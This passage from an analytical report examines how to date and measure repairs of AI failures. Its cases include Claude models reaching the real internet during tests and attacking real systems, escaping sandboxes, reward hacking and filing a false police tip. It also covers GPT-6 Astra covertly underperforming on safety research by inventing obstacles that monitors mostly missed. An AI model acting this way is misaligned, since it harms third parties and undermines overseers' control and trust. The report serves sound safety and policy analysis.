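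A person reading along could have acted on any of these lines, so they arguably qualify as first signals. If so, the first signal came within hours of the failure, and nobody read it for almost the whole lag. But each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours and there were more than 141,000 runs, so no staff could have read them all. Anthropic had run automated reviews after the fact on only a sample of its test transcripts. It has since introduced a monitor that stops a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, which should cut the lag for this kind of incident to minutes.

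The test environment had an open connection by January at the latest, and Anthropic stopped using it on 23 July, so the exposure lasted between 173 and 203 days. Staff identified the incidents a day after Anthropic stopped using the environment, so the time to mitigation, counted from recognition, is minus one day.

### How far a wider search can reassure

After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

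According to Anthropic, staff already knew of all four incidents when this enormous scan began, which contradicts The Next Web's report that the scan was needed to find them. The company ran the scan for reassurance, but how much reassurance it provided is an open question.

The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by trapping it twice and counting the animals caught both times. If the first search caught three incidents, the wider one caught four, and three were in both, the estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, with none left to find. This method assumes that the two searches miss things for unrelated reasons, which is doubtful here because Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the wider search, and both searches relied on AI models to do the reading. When Anthropic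 later ran one of its monitors for old transcripts on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only around 1% of the model's actions. Both searches could have missed an incident of a kind that AI models overlook.

METR's investigation might settle some of this. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR separately reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from that report alone and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so it doesn't verify the dates or whether the search was complete.

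### The diagnosis has a date too

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. Claude had been told there was no internet, so it arguably had good reason to think real computers were part of the exercise. By 31 August the company had changed its mind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blames poor operational security, but adds that the models themselves failed in two ways. They reasoned around evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The September assessment confirmed this view and called the two failures *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*.

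Anthropic first stated publicly that the models were at fault 38 days after finding the first three incidents, and its full assessment came 47 days after finding them. The repair time depends on the cause. If the failure was operational, Anthropic repaired it by closing the connection and improving the sandboxes, and it had resumed its cybersecurity tests by 31 August. If the models were at fault, those changes were only a mitigation, and the repair is not complete until a model demonstrably behaves differently.

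After several experiments, Anthropic now thinks that in July it relied too much on what Claude said it believed. In one experiment, researchers showed each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident separately to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about 1% of the time. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but did not do so during its task.

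In another experiment, researchers restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

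Reminders about the limits of the task lost much of their effect within three turns. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects this happens because the model tends to keep doing what it has been doing.

A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also counts against the operational explanation. AISI (2026) discovered in July that models had acted against real people during its tests, and that Mythos 5 had behaved worst. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so a wrong statement about the internet connection cannot explain these actions.

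The July diagnosis had some basis. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment. It found no sign that Mythos 5 was deliberately lying in its reasoning, and its attempts to read the model's internal state were inconclusive. But there were two failures with separate repair times, one in the environment and one in the models, and in July the company was counting only the one in the environment.

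Anthropic's July account was also too optimistic about progress. It noted that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself on realising that its target was real, and treated this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better. In September, Anthropic replayed the run from that point, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might still have stopped later in the others, but the good behaviour cited in July was partly luck.

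### Replaying the incidents with newer models

Replays can also test a repair. Anthropic restarted the incidents at critical moments, but with one of two newer models, Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, in place of the original. These are the approximate shares of replays in which each model backed off:

| Starting point | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 is about to commit to its plan | 23% | 100% | 85% |
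| The research model is about to attack unrelated computers | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 has just found the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |
| The research model is about to stop, as it did in the incident | 5.5% | 0% | 14% |

Mythos 5.1 did better than the original model in all three cases. Opus 5 did perfectly on the Mythos 5 transcript but no better than the original model on the two transcripts from the research model. An engineer who had only the Mythos 5 transcript would have declared Opus 5 fixed.

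Anthropic warns against reading too much into these figures. The newer model was given a long history of actions that were not its own and that it might never have taken, and in the first three tests it got only one turn. Replays are good for testing whether a model would continue a bad course of action, but they cannot show how often it would start one.

### What the simulated copy validates

To measure how often a model would start such an incident, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the scenario. The model gets an exercise it can solve only by going outside the permitted area, while an AI auditor simulates the rest of the internet and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did this in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus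 5 in 31%.

That is a large improvement on Mythos 5. But two older models did better on the test than the two newer ones meant to show progress. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, scored 22%, and Opus 4.6, an early version of which caused the January incident, scored 21%.

Chance may explain some of the gaps between Opus 4.7 and the newer models. If each model had 150 runs, the gaps are about two standard errors, which is borderline. Even so, these scores don't show that the newer models are safer than Opus 4.7, which was not safe enough.

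The more interesting explanation is that Opus 4.7 failed in a way the test does not reproduce. The test imitates what Mythos 5 did in its own incident and at AISI. Opus 4.7 had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers replayed that incident with a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems fell from about 69% to 23%. With an explicit prohibition from the operator, it fell to zero. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model had already identified it as real. A test for Mythos 5's failure can therefore easily give a good score to a model that fails the way Opus 4.7 did.

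The test therefore supports only the claim that, under these conditions, the newer models repeat Mythos 5's behavior less than half as often as Mythos 5 does. It does not rank models by how likely they are to cause an incident. The replay of Opus 4.7's own transcript is better evidence about that model's failure, and in it Mythos 5.1 backed off far more often than the original model.

The percentages are also a poor guide to how often this behaviour occurs. Anthropic thinks they are probably higher than a fixed environment would give, because the auditor pushes for bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often real work creates the same conditions. In AISI's runs, which used the real internet, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions 21% of the time. The gap between 21% and 82% is a reason not to treat 33% as a forecast, but it doesn't measure how much the auditor inflates the rate, because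 the tasks differed.

Whenever the newer models did something severely harmful, they first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that correctly spots a simulation and then misbehaves might have behaved well in reality, but Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's own study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it knows the simulation isn't real. That seems right for these models, because their stated beliefs had little to do with the evidence in front of them.

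The same doubt applies to good scores. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models scored better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

Results from a related test were more encouraging. Anthropic gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as its worst model on this test, but its chart shows a rate of 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6. As with the other scenario, how the models rank depends heavily on which version of the failure the test contains.

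Nobody had trained Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 to pass these tests, which makes their scores more credible. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, and it credits the improvement to training changes it had made independently. The scenarios have since become a standard part of its pre-release testing, so it will be harder to be confident that future models were not trained to pass them.

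### The search for a cause

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found several partial clues, some of which point in different directions, but no single root cause.

Researchers first measured the tendency in older models by putting each model through 12 scenarios five times. A model grader scored the bias from 1 (none) to 10. The Claude 4 models, which date from May 2025, and most of their successors averaged between 4.5 and 6. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the two newest models averaged less than 2. This type of failure was therefore more than a year old when Anthropic discovered these instances. Running a new test on old models can date a tendency even if nobody kept useful logs. But Mythos 5 scored slightly better than Opus 4.8, which had no comparable incident, so the scores do not explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than other models.

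The training records didn't explain it either. During reinforcement learning, models showed milder forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes, such as deciding that a forbidden shortcut technically complied with the rules. The rate fell over time for Mythos 5 and stayed roughly flat for several other models, but it should have risen if training had been rewarding this reasoning.

A decision made before the release of Mythos 5 looks more important. Anthropic had trained two versions, with and without some early exercises meant to teach the model appropriate limits. In one such exercise, the model was given an impossible task and rewarded for accepting failure. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it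 and now considers omitting the exercises a mistake. The slightly lower scores were arguably the first signal of the Mythos 5 failure, though they would have been hard to tell from noise at the time.

Anthropic later ran something close to a controlled experiment. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from halfway through its reinforcement learning, which scored 5.2 on the bias scale, and trained it with more of these exercises. The resulting model scored 2.8, while the finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1. This is good evidence that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, but weaker evidence about where the bias came from, because a treatment can work without reversing the cause.

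The other cause Anthropic suspects is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In February 2026, the company undid three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some earlier warnings as false alarms.

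To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's public models did so to the same degree. In a simplified re-creation of the Hugging Face attack, the reward-hacking model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did in any run.

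Reward hacking *can* produce behaviour of this sort, but whether it did so in the four incidents is uncertain. Mythos 5, the model behind the worst incident, was among the eight models that scored zero on the test that best separates a reward hacker from other models. The experiment also used a high concentration of bad environments. Anthropic says only that reward hacking was at least partly related to the incidents, and it does not regard cheating in training as the sole cause. This failure therefore has no repair date by the strictest standard, which requires a fix that removes a demonstrated cause.

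### A false police tip and covertly poor work

The wider search had found nothing else as serious, but it had not ruled out milder cases. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on other real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

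In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The public learned of it on 9 October, between 70 and 100 days after the event. The two-month delay includes both the time Anthropic took to detect the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Better monitoring would shorten only the time to detection, because the rest of the delay depends on how quickly the company decides to report what it has found.

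The tip seems to have done little harm because it ended up marked as spam, which Anthropic could hardly have counted on. For a police force, the relevant interval runs from when it receives the false information to when it is warned that the information is false. Whether the developer has found the cause or retrained the model doesn't affect that interval.

Searching logs works best when the failure leaves an obvious trace, such as a connection to a computer the model should not have been able to reach. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a failure that leaves almost no trace. Staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with safety research. A single transcript of this behaviour looks much like a real failure at a hard task, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

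OpenAI tested the impression by giving the model matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was supposed to improve AI capabilities, and about 10% when it was supposed to be safety research. If the items were independent, a tester would need around 250 of them under each description for a gap of that size to reach twice its standard error. An employee cannot establish such a gap by watching a handful of runs, but employees did suspect it, and their suspicion led to a test, unlike the unease of GPT-4o's testers.

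The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so the failure arose between the two models. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning. It did not find the exact cause, though the drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work.

It isn't obvious what a fix would look like. Some of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. If a later model openly refused those tasks, it would complete even fewer of the safety items, and the gap between 10% and 16% would grow even though the covert part of the failure was gone. A test of the fix would have to count the runs in which the model did poor work without saying so.

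## Incident registers and reporting laws: which dates they record

Post-mortems and log reviews cover only a handful of failures, mostly ones that a company chose to describe. Estimating typical repair times would require records of many failures, all kept in the same way. Possible sources include the incident reports that new laws require from AI developers, public databases of AI incidents, and the registers in which companies and security researchers log software faults. These records contain many dates, but they often lack the date on which a failure began and hardly ever include evidence that a repair worked.

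### What starts the reporting period

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If they discover that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law doesn't define "discovering", which could mean the day an employee first saw something odd or the day managers agreed on what had happened. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June to understand that its agents had attacked another firm.

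The law also covers very few failures. An incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, unless the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. On the known facts, the flattering GPT-4o update would not have qualified.

The 72-hour reporting deadline in New York's RAISE Act went through several wordings. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes an early version, in which the 72 hours ran from "learning of the incident" or from when the developer had enough information to reasonably believe it had happened. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor's memo on signing the bill announced that the 72 hours would instead start when the developer had "made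 or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. That would have let a company postpone its deadline by continuing to investigate.

The final version, which the law firm Davis Polk says the governor signed on 27 March 2026, combines the two. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report, counted from a determination or from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". A regulator could therefore argue that the period began before the company made its determination. The text doesn't specify which period applies when both do, but the reasonable-belief period would have little point if a company could always wait until it made a determination. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

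The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, and for general-purpose models. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did. It must report no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system "becomes aware" of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of people's rights.

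It is unclear whether a provider has to be aware only of the harm or also of its system's role in it. A serious incident is by definition one in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a provider might hear of the harm weeks before learning that its system played a part. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) discusses causation at length, with examples such as a wrong reading of a medical image that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't define "becomes aware". It says that an organisation that identifies a serious incident in a system it uses should tell the provider within 24 hours, which limits one source of delay.

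The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is more specific for the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, including those behind the main chatbots. Its reporting periods start when a company becomes aware of "the involvement of their model in the incident". A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and between two and 15 days for other kinds of harm. The code is voluntary, but the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act.

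If the rules of California, New York and the EU code had all applied to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had become aware of its models' role on 20 July, New York's deadline would have been 23 July, the code's 25 July and California's 4 August. All three periods would have run from the date OpenAI became aware, not from the start of the break-in or Hugging Face's own announcement.

As The Next Web noted, a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. The EU code partly addresses this problem, because companies that sign it undertake to check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for relevant information. If they do, they should recognize incidents sooner after the first public signal.

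### What developers have to put in a report

| Rule | What starts the period | Time allowed | Dates the developer must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days | Date of the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | A "determination", or facts that support a "reasonable belief" | 72 hours | Date of the incident |
| EU, Article 73, with the Commission's draft form | The provider or user "becomes aware" of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Start and end of the incident, detection, awareness that it was reportable, submission of the report |
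| EU code for general-purpose models | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Start and end of the incident |

None of the four requires a date of onset. The date of an incident is the date of the harm, so it corresponds to first occurrence. An investigator might work out the onset from the root cause analysis that the EU code requires, but only if the company found the cause.

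The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), records the most dates. A regulator could use it to separate the time a company took to notice an incident from the time it took to realise that the incident had to be reported. Regulators can't separate these delays in the Californian and New York reports, because neither state asks when the company detected the incident.

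None of these reporting rules require proof of a fix. California and New York ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Neither state requires any mention of a fix. The EU's draft form has boxes for corrective actions, root causes and whether the provider's risk assessment is still adequate, but none for the date of a fix or the result of a test.

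Under the EU code, a company's final report is due within 60 days after an incident is "resolved". The code's glossary counts an incident as resolved once the company has adopted measures to put right the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the risks. A filter added overnight might be enough, even if nobody had checked that it worked. A researcher who used these dates would therefore mostly be measuring time to mitigation, not time to repair.

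One provision of Article 73 could help with validation. During its investigation, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as alterations to consider. Even without this rule, a provider that wants to prove later that it removed the cause has good reason to keep a copy of the faulty system, because a quick rollback can destroy the conditions that produced the failure.

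Outsiders will see little of this information. California's reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack carries in full, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and New York has a similar exemption. Both states will publish only anonymised annual summaries. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for California's first summary, and New York's is due a year later. The summaries will give researchers no repair times unless the offices choose to include durations.

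California could still get some independent dates. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page invites members of the public, as well as developers, to report critical safety incidents confidentially. If a user reported an incident in March and the developer reported it in June, the office would have a first-signal date that the developer hadn't chosen.

European data on high-risk systems will take longer to appear. The National Law Review reports that lawmakers have postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The reporting duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models has not changed.

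### Databases of AI incidents

Public databases already hold many more cases. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some uncertainty about an incident's cause, the extent of its harm and the system's technical details is unavoidable. If the cause is uncertain, the date when someone removed it is uncertain too.

The study found that some uncertainty is unavoidable about an incident's cause, the extent of the harm and the system's technical details. Uncertainty about the cause also makes the date of its removal uncertain.

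*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the definitions used by two of the best-known incident registers, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The AI Incident Database counts alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". An OECD incident can also be a "series of events", which may have no single date. Neither definition mentions a fix, so an entry can be complete even if the failure is still happening.

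These databases' sources also limit the dates they can offer. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database draws mainly on news and trade media. A news article has a publication date and usually gives at least a rough date for the harm. It seldom reports when the developer changed the system, and even more rarely how the developer tested the change. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that the database groups all reports on an event under one number. Later articles can therefore fill some gaps, but journalists tend to stop covering a failure long before anyone validates a fix.

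Even start dates are often missing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to see whether the companies had already disclosed that kind of risk. It dated 1,036 of the incidents (54%) by when they started and the other 865 by the date of the record. In eight cases the start date was later than a precise record date, so the researchers had to go back to the sources.

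They also tested how much the choice of date mattered. When they used record dates throughout, 106 of the 1,036 incidents switched to "previously disclosed", because companies had published the relevant filings after the harm began but before the record date. The study's main pattern held. Repair times would be more sensitive to the choice, since measuring from the record date instead of the start of the harm shortens them by the full gap between the two.

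*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) comes closer to being a collection of durations for AI failures, though it measures time to detection rather than repair. Its dataset has 36 incidents from public sources and 14 invented composites, which it excludes from its frequency claims. It classifies 19 of the 36 real incidents as silent. Infrastructure failures took minutes to hours to detect on average, while the slowest class took months.

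The paper describes this as a difference of six orders of magnitude, which seems too high. A million minutes is almost two years, so the gap between minutes and months is closer to four or five. The slowest class also contains only five real incidents. The broad result is plausible, because an outage sets off ordinary alarms and a wrong but fluent answer does not, but the averages are too uncertain to use as estimates for AI failures in general.

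### Registers of security flaws and service incidents

Security researchers who find a flaw in an AI product often publish a timeline with the dates of their report, the vendor's acknowledgement and the patch. The acknowledgement reasonably dates recognition, and the patch dates either a mitigation or a deployed fix. These timelines usually lack the date of onset, and they lack a date for validation unless the researcher tries the attack again. Repeating the same attack is a weak test, because a patched chatbot may reject one malicious instruction but obey a reworded version.

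A timeline also requires somewhere to send the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) studied AI vendors' policies for people who report flaws. The first policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's in late 2018, although public reports of AI incidents went back to 2012 and academics published an attack for copying a model in 2016. For flaws from those years, a vendor's date of report may reflect when it began to accept such reports more than when anyone found the flaw.

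Ordinary software has much better records. The Zero Day Initiative reports newly found flaws to vendors, gives them 120 days to produce a fix, and publishes the dates of report and release. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, *SoK* (2026) found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. This stability is less informative than it looks because the medians leave out flaws that vendors never fixed, which would otherwise raise them.

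*SoK* also reports that Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, but took 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. The two groups of reports may concern different kinds of flaw, or the AI-assisted ones may explain the flaw better, so the difference does not establish that AI speeds up repairs.

Companies that run AI services keep similar records of outages and slowdowns. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) measures both the time to detection and the time to mitigation from an incident's onset, so late detection can't make mitigation look quick. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that incidents in generative AI services took about 70% longer to mitigate on average than those in other cloud services (1.12 against 0.65, in time units it doesn't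 convert into hours), partly because their root causes were harder to find.

Some incidents in that study ended without any repair, because the service recovered by itself or the monitoring system stopped detecting anything abnormal. Either is a reasonable endpoint for an outage, but when a model behaves badly only in certain conversations, the monitoring system may stop detecting problems just because those conversations haven't come up again.

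### Failures that are still open when the data end

An average repair time normally leaves out failures that nobody has repaired yet. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its data on security flaws, which cover only those that vendors had fixed and disclosed. If vendors were overwhelmed, the evidence might be in the flaws they had not yet fixed. Statisticians call such cases *censored* because the researcher knows how long they have lasted so far but not when they will end.

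Suppose an auditor follows ten AI failures for 60 days after their discovery. Developers fix four of them, after 5, 10, 20 and 40 days, and the other six are still open when the auditor stops. A company could truthfully report that the four fixes took 18.75 days on average. But the average for all ten must be at least 43.5 days, because each of the other six stays open for at least 60 days.

The standard way to include the open cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, named after the statisticians who published it in 1958. It estimates S(t), the share of failures still open t days after discovery:

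$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Each t_i is a day on which at least one fix arrives, d_i is the number of failures fixed that day, and n_i is the number that were open and under observation just before. Each factor is therefore the share of those failures that remained open after that day's fixes. For the ten failures, the calculation goes as follows:

| Day | Open and under observation | Fixed | Factor | Estimated share still open |
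|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.6 |

The estimate then stays at 0.6 until day 60. The estimated median repair time is the day the estimate falls to 0.5. It hasn't by day 60, so the auditor can say only that the estimated median is more than 60 days, over three times the average the company published.

In this example the formula gives the same result as a simple count, because the auditor followed every failure for 60 days or until it was fixed. The formula is more useful when follow-up times differ, as they do in a register that keeps gaining new cases. Suppose two of the six open failures entered the register so late that the auditor could watch them for only 15 days. They are still included in the calculation on days 5 and 10, but not on days 20 and 40. The estimate becomes 0.8 × 5/6 ≈ 0.67 on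 day 20 and 0.67 × 4/5 ≈ 0.53 on day 40. Dropping the two late cases would give 0.5, and treating them as open for the full 60 days would give 0.6.

The method assumes that failures stop being observed for reasons unrelated to how long they would take to repair. Records of AI failures could easily violate this assumption. California lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require it, so when a developer stops sending updates, the failure might be fixed or might have proved too hard to fix. The EU code is better here because it requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved. However, act legal remarks that one would expect the Commission's template for these reports to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, researchers may struggle to tell which cases are still open.

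A company that retires a model with a known failure protects users from that model but doesn't repair the failure. An analyst who treats the failure as censored assumes that developers would have repaired it about as fast as other failures, which is doubtful if the company retired the model because it couldn't find a fix.

A stricter definition of the fix also leaves more cases censored. OpenAI published dates for undoing the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic published dates for repairing the three Claude serving bugs of 2025, but neither published test results to validate the repairs. If a case closes only when a validation is published, all four are still open, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate stays at 1 regardless of the length of follow-up.

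A simpler measure is the share of failures fixed within a set period, which works if the researcher has followed every case for that long. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* uses it for Linux distributions, which had to ship fixes for flaws found with an Anthropic model. Among the flaws that were fixed, the median time to a fix stayed at one day. The study could also rule out a fall of more than about 11 percentage points in the share fixed within 90 days, which is more reassuring than the median because unfixed flaws lower that share.

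### Earlier detection can make repairs look slower

Medical screening can produce *lead-time bias*. If a test finds a cancer three years earlier but the patient dies on the same date as they would have without it, survival counted from diagnosis is three years longer, although the patient gained nothing. Similarly, detecting an AI failure earlier can lengthen the measured repair latency even if the fix date is unchanged, so better detection can make a developer look slower.

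In the following invented example, a failure begins on 1 March. The developer either waits for complaints or uses a monitor that catches it early.

| | Recognised | Fixed | Recognition to fix | Onset to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 20 April | 30 April | 10 days | 60 days |
| Monitor, but the fix comes no sooner | 11 March | 30 April | 50 days | 60 days |
| Monitor, and the fix comes sooner | 11 March | 10 April | 30 days | 40 days |

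The third case is best for users, who are exposed to the failure for 20 fewer days than without a monitor. But the latency counted from recognition is three times as long, so a regulator who ranked developers by that latency would penalise the one with the monitor.

The "time-to-review-and-patch" measure that Pistillo and colleagues propose is open to this bias, because the part that measures human staff starts when an AI monitor correctly flags an issue. They want governments to treat an increase in this time as a sign that reviewers are overloaded, but it could also increase because the company installed a monitor that flags problems earlier. Also publishing the time from onset to flag would help distinguish these two causes.

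Counting from onset removes the bias if a deployment log or tests of older models show when the failure began. Without that evidence, a change in latency counted from recognition is ambiguous, because either the start date or the end date could have shifted.

### Failures that never enter the records

Kaplan–Meier can handle a failure whose repair date is unknown, but not one that is missing from the data. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, AI harms are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most forms of harm. The recorded cases are not typical either. Incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational, according to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. In *Evaluation Blindness*, 83% of the incidents were of high or critical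 severity, partly because the study selected cases with documented harm.

It is hard to say which way this distorts repair times. Journalists have little to write about when a developer notices a fault within an hour and reverts it, so many very short repairs are probably missing. Failures that nobody finds are missing too, and these may last as long as the model is in use. Publicity could also speed up repairs, in which case the well-known failures would make developers look faster than they usually are.

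*SoK* found that most security flaws reported in bulk remained unfixed, and that whether a flaw was fixed appeared to depend on how the report reached the code's owner. A register that lists only carefully documented individual reports would miss most of those unfixed flaws.

Failures that last longer are also easier to find. Suppose two kinds of failure begin equally often, but one lasts ten days and the other 100. On any given day, about ten times as many of the longer kind are open, so a one-off check of running systems will find mostly those and make repairs look slower than they typically are. Searching complete logs largely avoids this problem, because old transcripts also contain failures that ended long ago.

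## Benchmarks and held-out tests of a fix

Incident registers hardly ever contain evidence that a fix worked. That evidence usually comes from tests, and the first date on which a developer can call a failure fixed is often the day the retrained model passes a benchmark. This date can be too early, because developers tend to use the same benchmark to make the fix and to judge it.

### How a fix comes to fit its test

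Engineers at the invented company whose assistant praises bad business plans write 200 test conversations, each containing a bad plan, and the assistant handles only half of them properly. The engineers then try one training method after another and keep the one with the highest score.

Some of the improvement will be luck. With 200 conversations and a true pass rate of 50%, a score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the engineers try 150 methods that all do nothing, the best of them will still appear to raise the pass rate by about nine points. (This assumes independent errors. Giving every method the same conversations makes the effect smaller.)

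The training data can cause a bigger problem. Engineers need examples to teach the assistant better behaviour, and the obvious source is conversations like the ones it failed. Training on these can raise the test score without anyone cheating, even if the assistant learns to criticise business plans but goes on praising bad poems. The assistant may also learn to criticise every plan, good or bad, which earns a perfect score if the test contains no good plans.

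A held-out evaluation guards against this, but only while nobody uses it to make or choose the fix. Suppose the engineers run their three best methods on a held-out test of the same size and keep the winner. If the three are equally good, the winner's score will be about three points too high. That error is small, but engineers who return to the same test after every new attempt will soon have the original problem again, even though the model has never trained on the held-out conversations. They need a separate test for the final figure. Machine-learning researchers call a test used for choosing a "validation set", which is confusing because a good score on it does not validate the fix.

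The held-out test also has to include kinds of work that the benchmark leaves out. If the benchmark consists of conversations about business plans, another 200 of them would show whether the first score was luck, but not whether the assistant still praises bad poems.

### Ten failures repaired by AI agents

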